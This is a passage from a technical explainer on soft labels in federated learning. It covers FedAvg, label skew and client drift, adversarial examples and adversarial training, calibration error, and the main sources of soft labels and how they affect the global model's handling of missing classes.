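# Soft labels in federated training and their effect on the robustness and calibration of the global model

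## Federated averaging, adversarial examples and calibration

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many clients, such as phones or hospitals, without the data leaving those clients. A client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends the new weights to a central server, which combines the weights from all the clients into a single global model.

A client usually trains a classifier on hard labels, which put probability 1 on one class and 0 on all the others. It can instead use soft labels, which spread probability over more than one class. Label smoothing, for instance, mixes the hard label with equal probabilities for every class. The choice of label affects the global model's robustness and calibration, which ordinary test accuracy does not measure. Robustness is how well the model performs when something is wrong with its inputs or training,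 and calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current global weights, $w_t$.
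2. Each chosen client $i$ starts from $w_t$ and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data. It takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss, moves the weights a short way against that gradient, and repeats until it has gone through its data a set number of times.
3. The client sends its new weights, $w_{t+1}^i$, back to the server.
4. The server averages the weights it receives, in proportion to the size of each client's data:

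$$w_{t+1} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, w_{t+1}^i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of examples on client $i$ and $n$ is the total over the clients in that round. A client with 300 examples counts three times as much as a client with 100. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

If every client took one gradient step on its full data, the average would equal one step of ordinary gradient descent on all the clients' data combined. Clients take many steps per round because communication is the main constraint. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, McMahan and colleagues reached 80% test accuracy after 280 rounds of FedAvg, compared with 3,750 rounds when clients took one gradient step per round. The clients in that experiment all held random samples of the same data, which makes training easier than when their data differ.

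Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average of the two networks was bad when they had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Clients in FedAvg start every round from the same weights, but the algorithm does not limit how far their weights then diverge.

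### The loss a client minimises

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for each input, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the largest $p_k$, and that largest probability is the model's confidence. Training compares $p$ with the target distribution $q$, usually through the cross-entropy loss:

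$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

With a hard label only one term survives, minus the logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. Putting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the $q_k$ sum to 1, gives $L = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k q_k z_k$. The derivative with respect to each logit is then very simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - q_k$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. Gradient descent therefore raises a logit when the prediction is below the target and lowers it when the prediction is above. If a three-class model outputs probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the hard label is the first class, the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a soft target of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, they are −0.2, 0.15 and 0.05.

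The more important difference between hard and soft labels appears late in training. With a hard label, the gradient reaches zero only when the model gives the labelled class a probability of 1. No finite logits can produce that probability, so training can keep widening the gaps between logits for as long as it runs. With a soft label that gives every class some probability, the gradient reaches zero at finite logits.

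### Label skew and client drift

Clients rarely hold the same mix of classes. For example, a hospital that specialises in a few diseases has mostly patients with those diseases. This is called label skew, which means that the class frequencies $P_i(y)$ differ between clients while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, is the same for all clients.

McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients held only two of the ten digits. If a client holds only 3s and 7s and trains on hard labels, its target for the digit 5 is 0 on every example. The gradient on the logit for 5 is therefore $p_5$, which is always positive, so gradient descent lowers that logit on every example. The same happens to the logits for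 the other seven missing digits, and the client has no examples that would raise any of them.

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) tested federated training on label-skewed CIFAR-10 data with five clients. After 400 rounds, all five received the same global model, so their accuracies were identical. After local training, each client's model did better than the global model on the classes it had plenty of and much worse on its rare classes, and its accuracy on missing classes was almost zero. Averaging the clients' models repairs part of this damage because other clients hold the missing classes, but training on skewed data takes more rounds. With one set of training parameters, McMahan and colleagues needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy on randomly divided MNIST and 229 rounds on the two-digit split.

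Most experiments use a more adjustable kind of skew, simulated with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1. In *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, Li, Diao and colleagues (2021) draw the clients' shares of each class from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\beta$ and divide the examples accordingly. A small $\beta$ gives most of a class to a few clients, and a large $\beta$ spreads it almost evenly. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) instead draws a class mix for each client. As its parameter approaches zero, each client ends up with one class, and as it approaches infinity, all clients have the same mix.

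The method is still common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses it with $\beta = 0.5$ and calls this severe heterogeneity. But difficulty can differ between two papers that use the same $\beta$. Dividing up each class separately also makes some clients much larger than others, and FedAvg weights clients by size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that artificial splits may also miss features of real client data. In their experiments on nine datasets, label skew was harder for federated algorithms than differences in the inputs or in the amount of data, and it was hardest when each client held a single class.

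Skew harms the global model through client drift. During local training, each client's weights move towards the optimum for that client's data, which may be far from the optimum for all the data. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) showed in *SCAFFOLD* that the server's average then moves towards the mean of the clients' optima, which is generally not the global optimum. For example, suppose a model has a single weight $w$, and two clients of equal size have the losses $w^2$ and $9(w-10)^2$, with optima at 0 and 10. The average loss is smallest at $w = 9$, because the second client's loss rises more steeply. But if both clients train to completion in every round, the server gets 5, the average of 0 and 10, after each round.

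Shorter local training reduces the error from client drift but requires more communication rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that drift persists even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. They showed that, for some well-behaved loss functions, the error of FedAvg after $R$ rounds is at least of order $G^2/(\mu R^2)$, where $G$ measures how much the clients' gradients differ and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves. Their SCAFFOLD algorithm and the older FedProx both aim to reduce drift without changing the labels. SCAFFOLD adds a correction to each local step, and FedProx penalises the local model's distance from the global model.

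### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

"Robustness" covers three separate problems in federated learning. An attacker may perturb the trained model's inputs at test time, even if every client trained honestly. Some of the clients' training examples may be mislabeled without any attacker being involved; *FedNoisy* (2023) is a benchmark for this problem. Finally, a dishonest client may send the server harmful updates, which McMahan and colleagues called corrupted updates and left out of their study. A measure that helps with one of these problems need not help with another.

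An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed by a small amount to make the model misclassify it. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change under a chosen measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three measures usually used for images. $L_0$ counts the changed pixels, $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Under $L_\infty$, an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a colour channel.

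Why should such small changes matter? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is linearity in high dimensions. Take a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If an attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the sum moves by about 3, although no input has moved by more than a hundredth. Goodfellow and colleagues turned the argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

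$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient is with respect to the input $x$, and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. A single step changes every pixel by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (pixel values run from 0 to 1), one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Its high confidence in these wrong answers makes this a failure of calibration as well as robustness.

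FGSM is fast, but one step along a curved loss surface can miss much of the available damage. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $s$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the budget around the original image. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an attacker can restart it many times.

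FGSM and PGD try to maximise the loss within a fixed perturbation budget, while two other common attacks, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, search for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises $\lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot g(x + \delta)$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $g$ is a function that is zero or negative exactly when the model misclassifies its input, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and causing a misclassification. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepFool as treating the boundary between classes as flat near the image, moving the image straight across it with a small overshoot, and repeating until the predicted class changes. Accuracy under either attack means little without a limit on the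 size of the perturbation, because a large enough perturbation can change the prediction for nearly any image.

Natural accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy on adversarial versions of those inputs under a stated attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack may succeed where that one fails. All four attacks also rely on gradients, so they can fail on a model with uninformative gradients even when many adversarial examples exist.

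The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The trainer runs a PGD attack on each batch to approximate the inner maximisation, then takes an ordinary gradient step on the perturbed images for the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum were small for every input, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model. PGD only approximates that maximum, so it cannot guarantee robustness, but Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Their best models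 kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

A model can still make wrong predictions with high confidence after adversarial training. In earlier experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the model's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%.

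### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ is correct. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. If fewer are correct, the model is over-confident, and if more are, it is under-confident. Both occur in federated learning. Chu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Model Calibration in Federated Learning*, report over-confident global models, while Peng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FedCal*, show a client with skewed data whose model is severely under-confident.

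The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ test predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

Take 100 predictions in two bins:

| Bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
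|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The model is over-confident in the high bin and under-confident in the low one, but the ECE does not distinguish between these errors. It also depends on the choice of bins. With all 100 predictions in one bin, the average confidence is 0.81, the accuracy is 0.77 and the ECE is only 0.04, because the two errors partly cancel. A low ECE also does not imply that a model is useful. If ten classes are equally common, a model that always predicts the same class with confidence 0.1 has an ECE of zero.

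In a federated system, a model's calibration error depends on whose data are used to measure it. Peng and colleagues define local calibration error on the distribution of one client's data and global calibration error on the pooled distribution of all clients. They estimate the global error on a test set held back from the pooled data. Label skew alone can make the two errors differ for the same model. Suppose a smudged digit is equally typical of a 3 and an 8. If the pooled data contain as many 3s as 8s, the right confidence in "3" is 0.5, but on a client with nine 3s for every 8 it is 0.9. The global model gives the same output for that image everywhere, so it may be well calibrated on the pooled data and still be badly calibrated for an individual client.

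In federated learning, "calibration" can also mean adjusting a model's logits. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* proposes FedLC, which subtracts an amount from each logit during local training, with larger amounts for classes that have fewer examples on the client. This forces the model to separate rare classes by a wider margin, with the aim of improving accuracy. Both Peng and colleagues and Chu and colleagues warn that such work does not address the gap between confidence and accuracy. "Logit adjustment" is a clearer name for it. The adjustment could even make the model's confidence less accurate on a client's own data, because it discounts the class frequencies that determine the right confidence.

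## What a soft label is and where a client gets one

In a problem with $K$ classes, a label is a list of $K$ nonnegative numbers, $q_1, \dots, q_K$, that sum to 1. It is soft if at least two of the numbers are above zero. The cross-entropy loss accepts any such list, so a client can switch to soft labels by changing only the target, and the server's averaging step stays the same.

A client can get soft labels from five sources:

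| Source | What the extra probability carries | What the client needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | Nothing about the individual example, only a limit on confidence | The number of classes and a smoothing weight |
| The global model or an ensemble | Which other classes the example resembles, according to models trained on more than this client's data | The global model, which FedAvg already sends, or several models or their predictions |
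| The client's own earlier predictions | Which examples the client's model has found hard | Saved predictions or saved weights |
| Mixed inputs | How much of each original example is in the mixture | Two labelled examples and a random share |
| Human annotators | How often people disagree about the example, and between which classes | Several judgements per example |

Label smoothing always leaves the given class with the highest probability. Soft labels from models or annotators can give another class more probability, which changes the most likely class as well as spreading probability across classes. A fair comparison between soft and hard labels has to separate these two effects.

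### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share $\alpha$ of the probability away from the hard label and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, including the true one. If $c$ is the true class, the new label is

$$q_c = 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\alpha, \qquad q_k = \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for } k \neq c$$

With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the true class gets 0.955 and each of the other nine gets 0.005. In *Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (2023), Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues have every client apply this formula with the same small $\alpha$ for all examples. An earlier method by Lin and colleagues instead made the label depend on the size of the adversarial perturbation.

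Some papers use a slightly different formula. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, put $1-\alpha$ on the true class and $\alpha/(K-1)$ on each other class. With ten classes, their $\alpha = 0.045$ gives the same label as $\alpha = 0.05$ in the formula above.

The smoothed label fixes how far apart the logits should be. The gradient is zero when $p_k = q_k$ for every class, and the softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to $e$ raised to the difference between their logits. At the minimum of the loss, therefore,

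$$z_c - z_k = \ln\frac{q_c}{q_k} = \ln\frac{0.955}{0.005} = \ln 191 \approx 5.25$$

For any $K$ and $\alpha$ the gap is $\ln\big(1 + K(1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)$, which grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero, the hard-label case.

The loss itself shows why a wider gap stops paying. If all nine wrong classes have the same logit and the true class is ahead by $g$, the loss is

$$L(g) = \ln(1 + 9e^{-g}) + 0.045\,g$$

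The first term is the ordinary hard-label loss, which falls as $g$ grows. The second term penalizes giving the wrong classes too little probability, and it rises with $g$. Their sum, the smoothed loss, is smallest at $g \approx 5.25$, where it is about 0.28 nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithms are natural). At $g = 10$ the hard-label loss is 0.0004, but the smoothed loss has risen to 0.45.

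The minimum of 0.28 is the entropy of the label, and no model can get below it. A client that reports a training loss of 0.28 on these labels has fitted them perfectly, so its loss is not comparable with that of a client using hard labels. Both the gap and the minimum depend on the number of classes as well as on $\alpha$:

| Classes | $\alpha$ | True class | Each other class | Logit gap | Minimum loss (nats) |
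|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.955 | 0.005 | 5.25 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.001 | 6.80 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9001 | 0.0001 | 9.11 | 1.01 |

The formula can also be read as a hard-label loss plus a penalty. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, split the smoothed loss into $(1-\alpha)$ times the hard-label loss and $\alpha$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's prediction, up to a constant. The KL divergence measures how badly one distribution approximates another, and is zero when they are the same. Here it differs from the average distance between the largest logit and all the logits by at most $\ln K$, so smoothing roughly amounts to a penalty on spreading the logits out. How this affects the global model's confidence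 after averaging depends on the clients' models together.

The even spread is also the method's main weakness. A photograph of a cat gets the same probability on "dog" as on "truck". *Label Smoothing++* (2025) replaces the uniform distribution with a separate probability vector for each class, so that related classes can get more. An even spread may also work poorly on unbalanced data, where a few classes hold most of the examples. Shen and colleagues found that smoothing slightly lowered accuracy in most of their tests on such data. One network's accuracy fell from 41.0% to 40.0% on an unbalanced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They trained each network centrally, but a client with skewed labels has the same kind of imbalance.

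### Predictions of the global model or an ensemble

In knowledge distillation, one model (the student) trains to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher's probabilities differ from example to example. It may give one cat photograph some probability of being a dog and another some probability of being a fox, and the student can learn from both.

A well-trained teacher often puts nearly all its probability on one class, which leaves little for the student to learn from the rest. Distillation therefore softens the teacher's output with a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

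$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck are 6, 3 and 0. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At $T = 3$ they are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order of the classes stays the same, but the student gets a much stronger signal that the image looks more like a dog than a truck. As $T$ grows without limit, the output approaches the uniform distribution and this signal disappears.

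Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, give the usual loss for the student. With $H$ for cross-entropy, $y$ for the hard label, $p^t$ for the teacher's output and a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it is

$$(1-\lambda)\,H(y, p) + \lambda\, T^2\, H\big(p^t(T), p(T)\big)$$

The second term uses the same temperature $T$ for the student's output as for the teacher's. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the smaller gradient at higher temperatures. Dividing the logits by $T$ scales the gradient by $1/T$, and the softened distributions are closer together, which scales it by roughly another $1/T$. Without the correction, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms.

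A client can soften a teacher's output without seeing the logits. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) describes a method that raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then divides each result by their total so that they sum to 1. This gives exactly the same probabilities as dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax.

In FedAvg the easiest teacher to obtain is the global model, because each participating client already downloads it at the start of every round. The client keeps a frozen copy and runs its own examples through it to get soft labels, which takes extra computation but no extra communication. *Trustworthy Federated Label Distribution Learning under Annotation Quality Disparity* (Wu, Kou et al., 2026) uses the global model this way. Each client trains partly on its own labels and partly to match the global model's logits, and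 clients with poorer annotations give the global model more weight. Wu, Kou and colleagues reason that averaging many clients' models cancels the mistakes peculiar to each client's annotators.

Getting soft labels from an ensemble requires more communication than getting them from a single model. An ensemble averages its models' predictions, so if two models give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the soft label for that class is 0.6. FedAvg instead averages the models' weights and sends clients a single model, which does not preserve the disagreement between the original models. To compute ensemble labels on its private examples, a client must download every model in the ensemble. The version of the ResNet-18 image classifier that Dang and colleagues used has about 11.2 million weights, so an ensemble of five would require sending each client about 56 million numbers. Federated distillation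 avoids sending the models by exchanging predictions on shared inputs.

Storing a teacher's predictions in advance can also require a lot of storage. *Hard Labels In!*, a study of compressed training sets outside federated learning, reports that soft labels can take up 30 to 40 times as much space as the images. Keeping fewer labels per image causes a different problem when training uses small crops, because a close-up of part of a cat may look more like a rabbit. The study addresses this by bringing back the hard labels for the middle stage of training.

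*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tested how much of the benefit of distillation comes from the teacher's knowledge and how much from the softness of the labels alone, by replacing the teacher's output with a uniform distribution. Students trained this way, or with ordinary label smoothing, were at least as accurate as distilled students. Only the distilled students came to resemble the teacher, and they also picked up some of its errors. A client that learns from a poor global model could pick up that model's errors in the same way.

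The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found similar gains from smoothing and distillation on the full CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image sets, but only distillation kept its gains when students had part of the data. Clients usually have small datasets, so the partial-data result is probably more relevant to them. In language-model training, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that distillation helped most on hard words, whereas smoothing should help most on easy ones. The researchers measured the effect of distillation but calculated that of smoothing from a formula, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The review *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) concludes that distillation both passes on information about the classes and acts partly like smoothing that adapts to each example.

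### Teachers trained with label smoothing

Label smoothing can make a model a worse teacher because it removes most of the information about which wrong classes an example resembles, such as that one cat looks like a dog and another like a fox. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) examined the activations in the last layer before the logits. In networks trained on hard labels, the examples of a class formed a broad cluster, with some closer to one wrong class and some to another. With smoothing, the clusters were tight and each example was about equally far from all the wrong classes, because the smoothed target gives every wrong class the same probability.

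Müller and colleagues then measured how this affects students. On MNIST, a teacher trained with hard labels and dropout (randomly switching off units) had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student had a higher one, 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of hard-label teachers did better than students trained directly with label smoothing. Students of teachers trained with smoothing did no better than the directly trained students, and sometimes did worse.

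They also estimated, for 600 training images from two classes, how much the difference between two logits reveals about which image produced it. Late in training the estimate was only slightly above $\ln 2$, the value at which the logits identify only the class, as a hard label already does.

Shen and colleagues accepted that smoothing loses information but disputed the conclusion. They argued that the lost information mostly concerns classes that are easy to tell apart anyway, such as a poodle and a fish, while smoothing moves similar classes, such as two breeds of poodle, further apart. In their ImageNet experiments, they compared two teachers with nearly the same accuracy (76.1%), one trained on hard labels and the other with smoothing. Their students reached 71.4% and 71.8% accuracy respectively, or 76.3% and 77.1% when the student was as large as the teacher. The gains were larger on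 a set of bird photographs, but there the smoothed teacher was itself 1.6 percentage points more accurate, so it is harder to tell how much of the gain came from smoothing's effect on the teacher's soft labels.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues proposed that temperature explains the conflict. They found that with a smoothed teacher and a high temperature, the student's examples of one class drift towards similar classes, which undoes the extra separation. They recommend $T = 1$ for smoothed teachers, as Shen and colleagues had used. The explanation fits the MNIST result, because Müller and colleagues matched logits directly, which is equivalent to using a high temperature. It fits their CIFAR-10 result less easily, because the smoothed teachers in that experiment also used $T = 1$.

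These experiments all used a single teacher trained in one place. In a federated system, the issue arises if clients smooth their labels and then use the resulting global model as a teacher. On this evidence, a temperature of 1 is safer, but averaging may change what the teacher's logits contain.

### Earlier predictions and mixed inputs

A client can also act as its own teacher, which is called self-distillation. It mixes the hard labels with its model's predictions from an earlier stage of training. With 5,000 examples and ten classes, it has to either store 50,000 numbers or keep the old weights and recompute the predictions.

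These labels contain no information from other clients. On a client with only 3s and 7s, they give the other eight digits almost no probability, but they can still distinguish a clear 3 from one that looks like a 7. They may also be out of date, because a client the server rarely picks can go many rounds without making new predictions.

Mixing inputs creates a soft label from two hard ones. In the method known as mixup, the client draws a random share $r$ between 0 and 1 and blends two examples and their labels in the same proportion:

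$$\tilde{x} = r\,x_i + (1-r)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = r\,y_i + (1-r)\,y_j$$

A client can make a soft label by blending two of its training images. If the blend is 70% cat and 30% truck, its label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 truck. If both images belong to the same class, the label remains hard. The client needs nothing from the server, but it can mix only the classes it has. The probabilities describe how the client made the image and contain no information about whether cats resemble trucks.

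CutMix, a related method, pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels according to area. Shen and colleagues found that CutMix reduced the variation among predictions within each class more than label smoothing did in the same network. A model trained with mixed inputs may therefore lose some of the same information as a teacher trained with label smoothing.

### Labels from several annotators

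When several people label the same image, their answers form a distribution. The probability on classes other than the most common one reflects real difficulty that the annotators had with the image. However, a client needs several judgements for each example, and it usually has to collect them itself because its data are private. The distribution is also coarse when there are few annotators. If six people each choose one class, every probability is a multiple of one sixth.

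Collecting more answers can also correct wrong labels, which makes it hard to know why a model improves. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They took images from MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST, a synthetic set in which each image blends two digits and a model supplies the label distribution. They deliberately included many difficult images. For each image, about six of the 480 annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9.

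In one of their two schemes, a "yes" counts as 1 and an "unsure" as 0.5. Each annotator's answers are scaled to sum to 1, then averaged with the others'. Suppose one person answers "yes" to the digit 1 and "unsure" to the digit 7, and another answers "yes" to 1 only. Their distributions over 1 and 7 are (2/3, 1/3) and (1, 0), so the soft label is 5/6 for 1 and 1/6 for 7.

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on the original labels, on these soft labels, and on hard labels for the class the new annotators favoured. The hard majority labels are an important control because they include any corrections but not the annotators' uncertainty. The results below are for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on test images where annotators disagreed. Accuracy is agreement with the annotators' top class, and KL divergence is from the annotators' distribution to the model's (lower is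 better).

| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST KL | Ambiguous-MNIST accuracy | Ambiguous-MNIST KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.214 | 56.3% | 1.612 |
| New majority, hard | 73.7% | 1.661 | 60.7% | 0.905 |
| Human soft labels | 76.6% | 0.669 | 65.1% | 0.479 |

On MNIST, the new majority label differed from the original for only about 3% of images, and relabelling alone barely improved accuracy. On Ambiguous-MNIST, it differed for about 33%, and relabelling added 9 to 15 percentage points on images where all annotators agreed. Making the labels soft added another 4 to 7. Comparing only the first and last rows would make both gains look like the effect of soft labels.

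The original labels for Ambiguous-MNIST were already soft, but they came from a model. Networks trained on them did worse than networks trained on hard labels from people, so softness did not make up for inaccurate probabilities. The networks' confidence also followed human doubt much more closely after training on human soft labels. For one network on Ambiguous-MNIST, the correlation between its confidence and the share of unsure annotators was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with the model's labels. Pavlovic and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that people do not label mixup images according to the mixing share, so the probabilities in mixed labels may be inaccurate too.

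The KL results favour soft labels partly because the test distribution came from the same annotation process as the training labels. The main comparison also left out label smoothing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a client could get from smoothing alone. The networks were small, and each dataset had only about 2,000 training images, all of them digits. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming similar results for natural or medical images.

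### Label distribution learning

So far each example has had one true class, and the soft label has expressed uncertainty about which class it is. In label distribution learning, several labels can apply to the same example, and the numbers describe how strongly each one applies. For example, a photograph of a face might have the label 0.6 happiness and 0.4 surprise. If there is only one true class, this label means the face is probably happy but may be surprised instead. In label distribution learning, it means the face shows both emotions, with more happiness than surprise.

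Wu and colleagues study soft labels in federated learning. For two of their four datasets, ten experts marked every emotion they saw in each face from a list of eight, and their combined votes form the label distribution. The other two datasets use distributions over five grades of image quality. Training can use the same cross-entropy loss as with hard labels, since that loss accepts any distribution as a target.

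Label distribution learning needs a different evaluation. A model that outputs 0.6 happiness and 0.4 surprise for the face is exactly right and should not be trained to be more certain. The expected calibration error depends on how often the top class is correct, which makes little sense when two labels apply at once. A better test is the distance between the whole predicted distribution and the whole target. Label distribution learning concerns the labels that apply to a single example, but its name is easily confused with label skew, which concerns how common each class is on a client.

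## Why clients train on soft labels when their data differ

The main reason to give clients soft labels is label skew. The argument has three steps:

1. If a client lacks some classes, hard labels push the logits of those classes down on every training example.
2. This damages what the global model had learned about those classes from other clients.
3. Soft labels limit the push, so the client sends back a less damaged model.

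The first step follows from the loss function, and several experiments support the second. The third has weaker support, because limiting the push does not reliably help by itself. Soft labels from the global model do help, but probably because they carry information about the missing classes.

### The gradient on a missing class

Take again the client that holds only 3s and 7s. Let $h$ be an image's features, meaning the activations of the network's last hidden layer, and let $w_k$ be the weights for class $k$, so that $z_k = w_k \cdot h$. The gradient on each logit is $p_k - q_k$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the client's data changes the weights for class $k$ by

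$$\Delta w_k = -\eta \sum_i (p_{i,k} - q_{i,k})\, h_i$$

*MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits this sum into a pull and a push. With hard labels, each example of class $k$ pulls $w_k$ towards its own features with strength $1 - p_{i,k}$, and every other example pushes $w_k$ away from its features with strength $p_{i,k}$. The client has no 5s, so its examples only push the weights for 5 away.

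The push also affects images of 5s, which the client never sees. On a new image with features $h$, the logit for 5 changes by $-\eta \sum_i p_{i,5}\,(h_i \cdot h)$. In many networks the features are never negative, so the products $h_i \cdot h$ cannot be negative either. The logit for 5 therefore falls on any image that shares features with the client's 3s and 7s, and real 5s share plenty. The changes in the ten logits also sum to zero, so 3 and 7 together gain whatever the eight missing digits lose. (This calculation holds the features fixed, but local training changes them too.)

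Label smoothing raises the target for a missing class from 0 to $\alpha/K$, so the gradient on its logit becomes $p_k - \alpha/K$. With ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, the two kinds of label compare as follows:

| Probability the model gives the missing class | Gradient, hard label | Gradient, smoothed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.009 |

With hard labels, training always pushes down the logit of an incorrect class, though less strongly as that class's probability falls. With label smoothing, the push stops when the probability reaches 0.01 and reverses below that, raising the logit.

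However, this limit applies only to images the client has. The smoothed target for 5 is 0.01 on every 3 and 7. A client can fit those labels perfectly with a model that gives 5 a probability of 0.01 on every image, including real 5s. Smoothing stops the logit from falling indefinitely, but it does not penalize the model for losing the features that distinguish a 5 from a 3.

### What the global model forgets

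Averaging repairs only part of this damage. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, showed this on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. Local training improved accuracy on each client's own class mix but sharply reduced it on a mix weighted towards the classes that client had little of. After averaging, the new global model was also less accurate on the under-represented classes than the model the clients had started from.

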